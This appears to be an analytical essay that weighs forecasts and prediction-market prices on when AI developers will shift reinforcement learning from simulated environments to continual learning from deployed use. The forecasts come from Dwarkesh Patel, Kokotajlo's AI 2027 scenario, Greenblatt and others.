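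In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow predicts that developers will return to larger pretraining runs. A reasoning model generates many tokens for every answer, and a larger, smarter model would need fewer, so at some point pretraining a better model costs less than paying for longer reasoning. The larger pretraining runs that Kourabi and Patel describe at Google, Anthropic and xAI fit this prediction. But tmychow gives no date, and growth in pretraining reduces RL's share of training compute only if RL grows more slowly than pretraining.

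Dwarkesh Patel makes a different argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Laboratories pay for environments that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

If his first possibility came true, RL in purpose-built environments could peak and then decline. But he reports a good objection, that teaching a skill once before release is much more efficient than having the model relearn it for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. Even if he is right, training models in the common skills could still take a great deal of RL compute.

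### Dates for learning on the job

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the January 2027 chapter, "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning", OpenBrain trains a model almost continuously by RL on a growing collection of games, coding problems and research tasks. Every day it updates the model's weights using data that the previous day's version generated. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

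By March 2026 Cursor was already updating Composer more than once a day, but these updates were only a small addition to its training in simulation. In the chapter, by contrast, OpenBrain improves Agent-2 mainly through continuous training. The data sources also differ, because OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on prepared tasks and the chapter doesn't describe the model learning from customers.

Kokotajlo explained that part a few weeks later, in a reply to Dwarkesh Patel. In June 2025, Patel had given a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences as well as a human editor would. Kokotajlo replied that he put the 50% mark at the end of 2028. He explained that in the scenario, developers give a model extra training runs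 every week and then every day, with more and more data from real work, until they find a more elegant method in mid-2027.

The four-year gap comes mostly from Kokotajlo's assumption that AI systems will first become superhuman programmers and then speed up AI research so much that an advance due in 2032 arrives in 2028. Dwarkesh Patel doubts that a system without a child's ability to learn could invent that ability. Kokotajlo plausibly answers that such systems need only speed up the ordinary process of research. But in December 2025, he too said he expected the change to take longer than in the scenario.

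Kokotajlo has also guessed that there is about an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough, such as online learning, that would itself lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two. Over three years that comes to about 22%. This is compatible with his 50% for 2028, because in that forecast he expects superhuman programmers to arrive first and online learning to follow from their work.

Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on the June essay, expected AI research to be fully automated before any model matched the best humans at learning from few examples. He thought companies did little complex RL on deployed models because they could find easier improvements elsewhere. If he is right, that would explain why the method remained rare even though Cursor had shown it could work, and its use could spread quickly once the easier improvements run out.

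Two predictions can be checked at the end of 2026. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in December 2025 that laboratories would probably release something in 2026 "which they call continual learning", but that the human-level version would take another 5 to 10 years. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas went further, telling the No Priors podcast that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way in 2026". The blog is a weak source for his exact words, and people could disagree about what counts as satisfying, since memory files or longer contexts might satisfy some users without changing the weights.

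By June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel was describing a much earlier change. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines that at the end of 2027 models improve mainly through experience after release. In his scenario, an agent works with someone for a week and gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-up the developer trains the base model to absorb what the agent learned.

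This is consistent with his date of 2032, because millions of slow learners could together produce most of a model's progress, but it fits poorly with his earlier argument that returns from deployment will shrink quickly. In December he wrote that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would probably see little new. The timetable is also tight, because weekly ratings allow at most 52 rounds a year and the plan needs agents that can work usefully for a week.

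Even if all these predictions came true, most RL might not come from deployment:

| Prediction | Date | How it could come true with most RL still in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: a model in nearly continuous training | January 2027 | the developer supplies prepared tasks |
| Dwarkesh Patel: models improve mainly after release | end of 2027 | the model copies what it learned in a session, without RL |
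| Kokotajlo: flexible online learning | even odds by end of 2028 | AI systems study users' problems and build practice environments |
| Dwarkesh Patel: learning on the job as well as a person | even odds by 2032 | the model rehearses in simulations it writes itself |

Dwarkesh Patel prefers a form of self-distillation for the second row, in which the model learns to behave without access to the session as it would with access to all of it. Whether this counts as RL depends on the definition.

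The last row covers his more speculative idea, which he calls "dreaming". He compares it to EfficientZero, a game-playing program that could probably beat a human beginner at an unfamiliar Atari game after two hours of play, because it practised dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. A language model that did the same for a customer's work would use a huge amount of RL compute on a small amount of real experience. The first crossover could then come sooner, but nearly all the rollouts would still be simulated.

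### Betting on weights that change after release

Another Manifold question, *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*, concerns learning after release more directly. LMArena is a website that ranks models by users' votes. To count, a top-ten model must have a public version whose weights change automatically during or after users' sessions. The learning must accumulate, and updates in weekly batches don't qualify.

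The price on Manifold rose from 36% in December 2025 to 57% in May 2026. The market's creator had tightened the rules in January, which, all else equal, should have lowered the price. But the rise is weak evidence of a change in expert opinion, because only three people had traded by December and 12 by May, and one of them had offered to bet a large sum on NO at 50%.

A companion question on Manifold, whose title gave a deadline one year earlier, stood at 25% in March 2026. Its description still gave the later deadline, so traders may have disagreed about which one applied.

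These questions could resolve YES because of training that uses very little RL compute. For example, a laboratory might update a small set of extra weights for each customer overnight to fit their preferences, while still doing nearly all its RL in simulation before release. The questions would resolve NO if a laboratory did most of its RL on users' sessions but trained only once a month.

Serving costs also affect which kind of learning comes first. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once. A large company with its own fully updated copy could produce that much traffic, but one person with a private copy could pay over 100 times as much per token. Fully personalized weights are therefore likely to reach large organizations first, while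 individual users share a common model or get only small additions to it.

Dwarkesh Patel gives no date in that essay, but he describes changes that outsiders could observe without knowing any compute figures. Laboratories that learned mainly from deployment would have reason to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, or to keep their best models from those who refuse. They would also want to release models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Under continual learning, that delay would have meant losing four months of experience to competitors. Shorter gaps between internal use and public release would be only weak evidence, since competition also pushes laboratories to release early. Discounts for training rights on difficult professional work would be stronger evidence, because a laboratory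 would have little reason to pay for those sessions unless it could learn from them.
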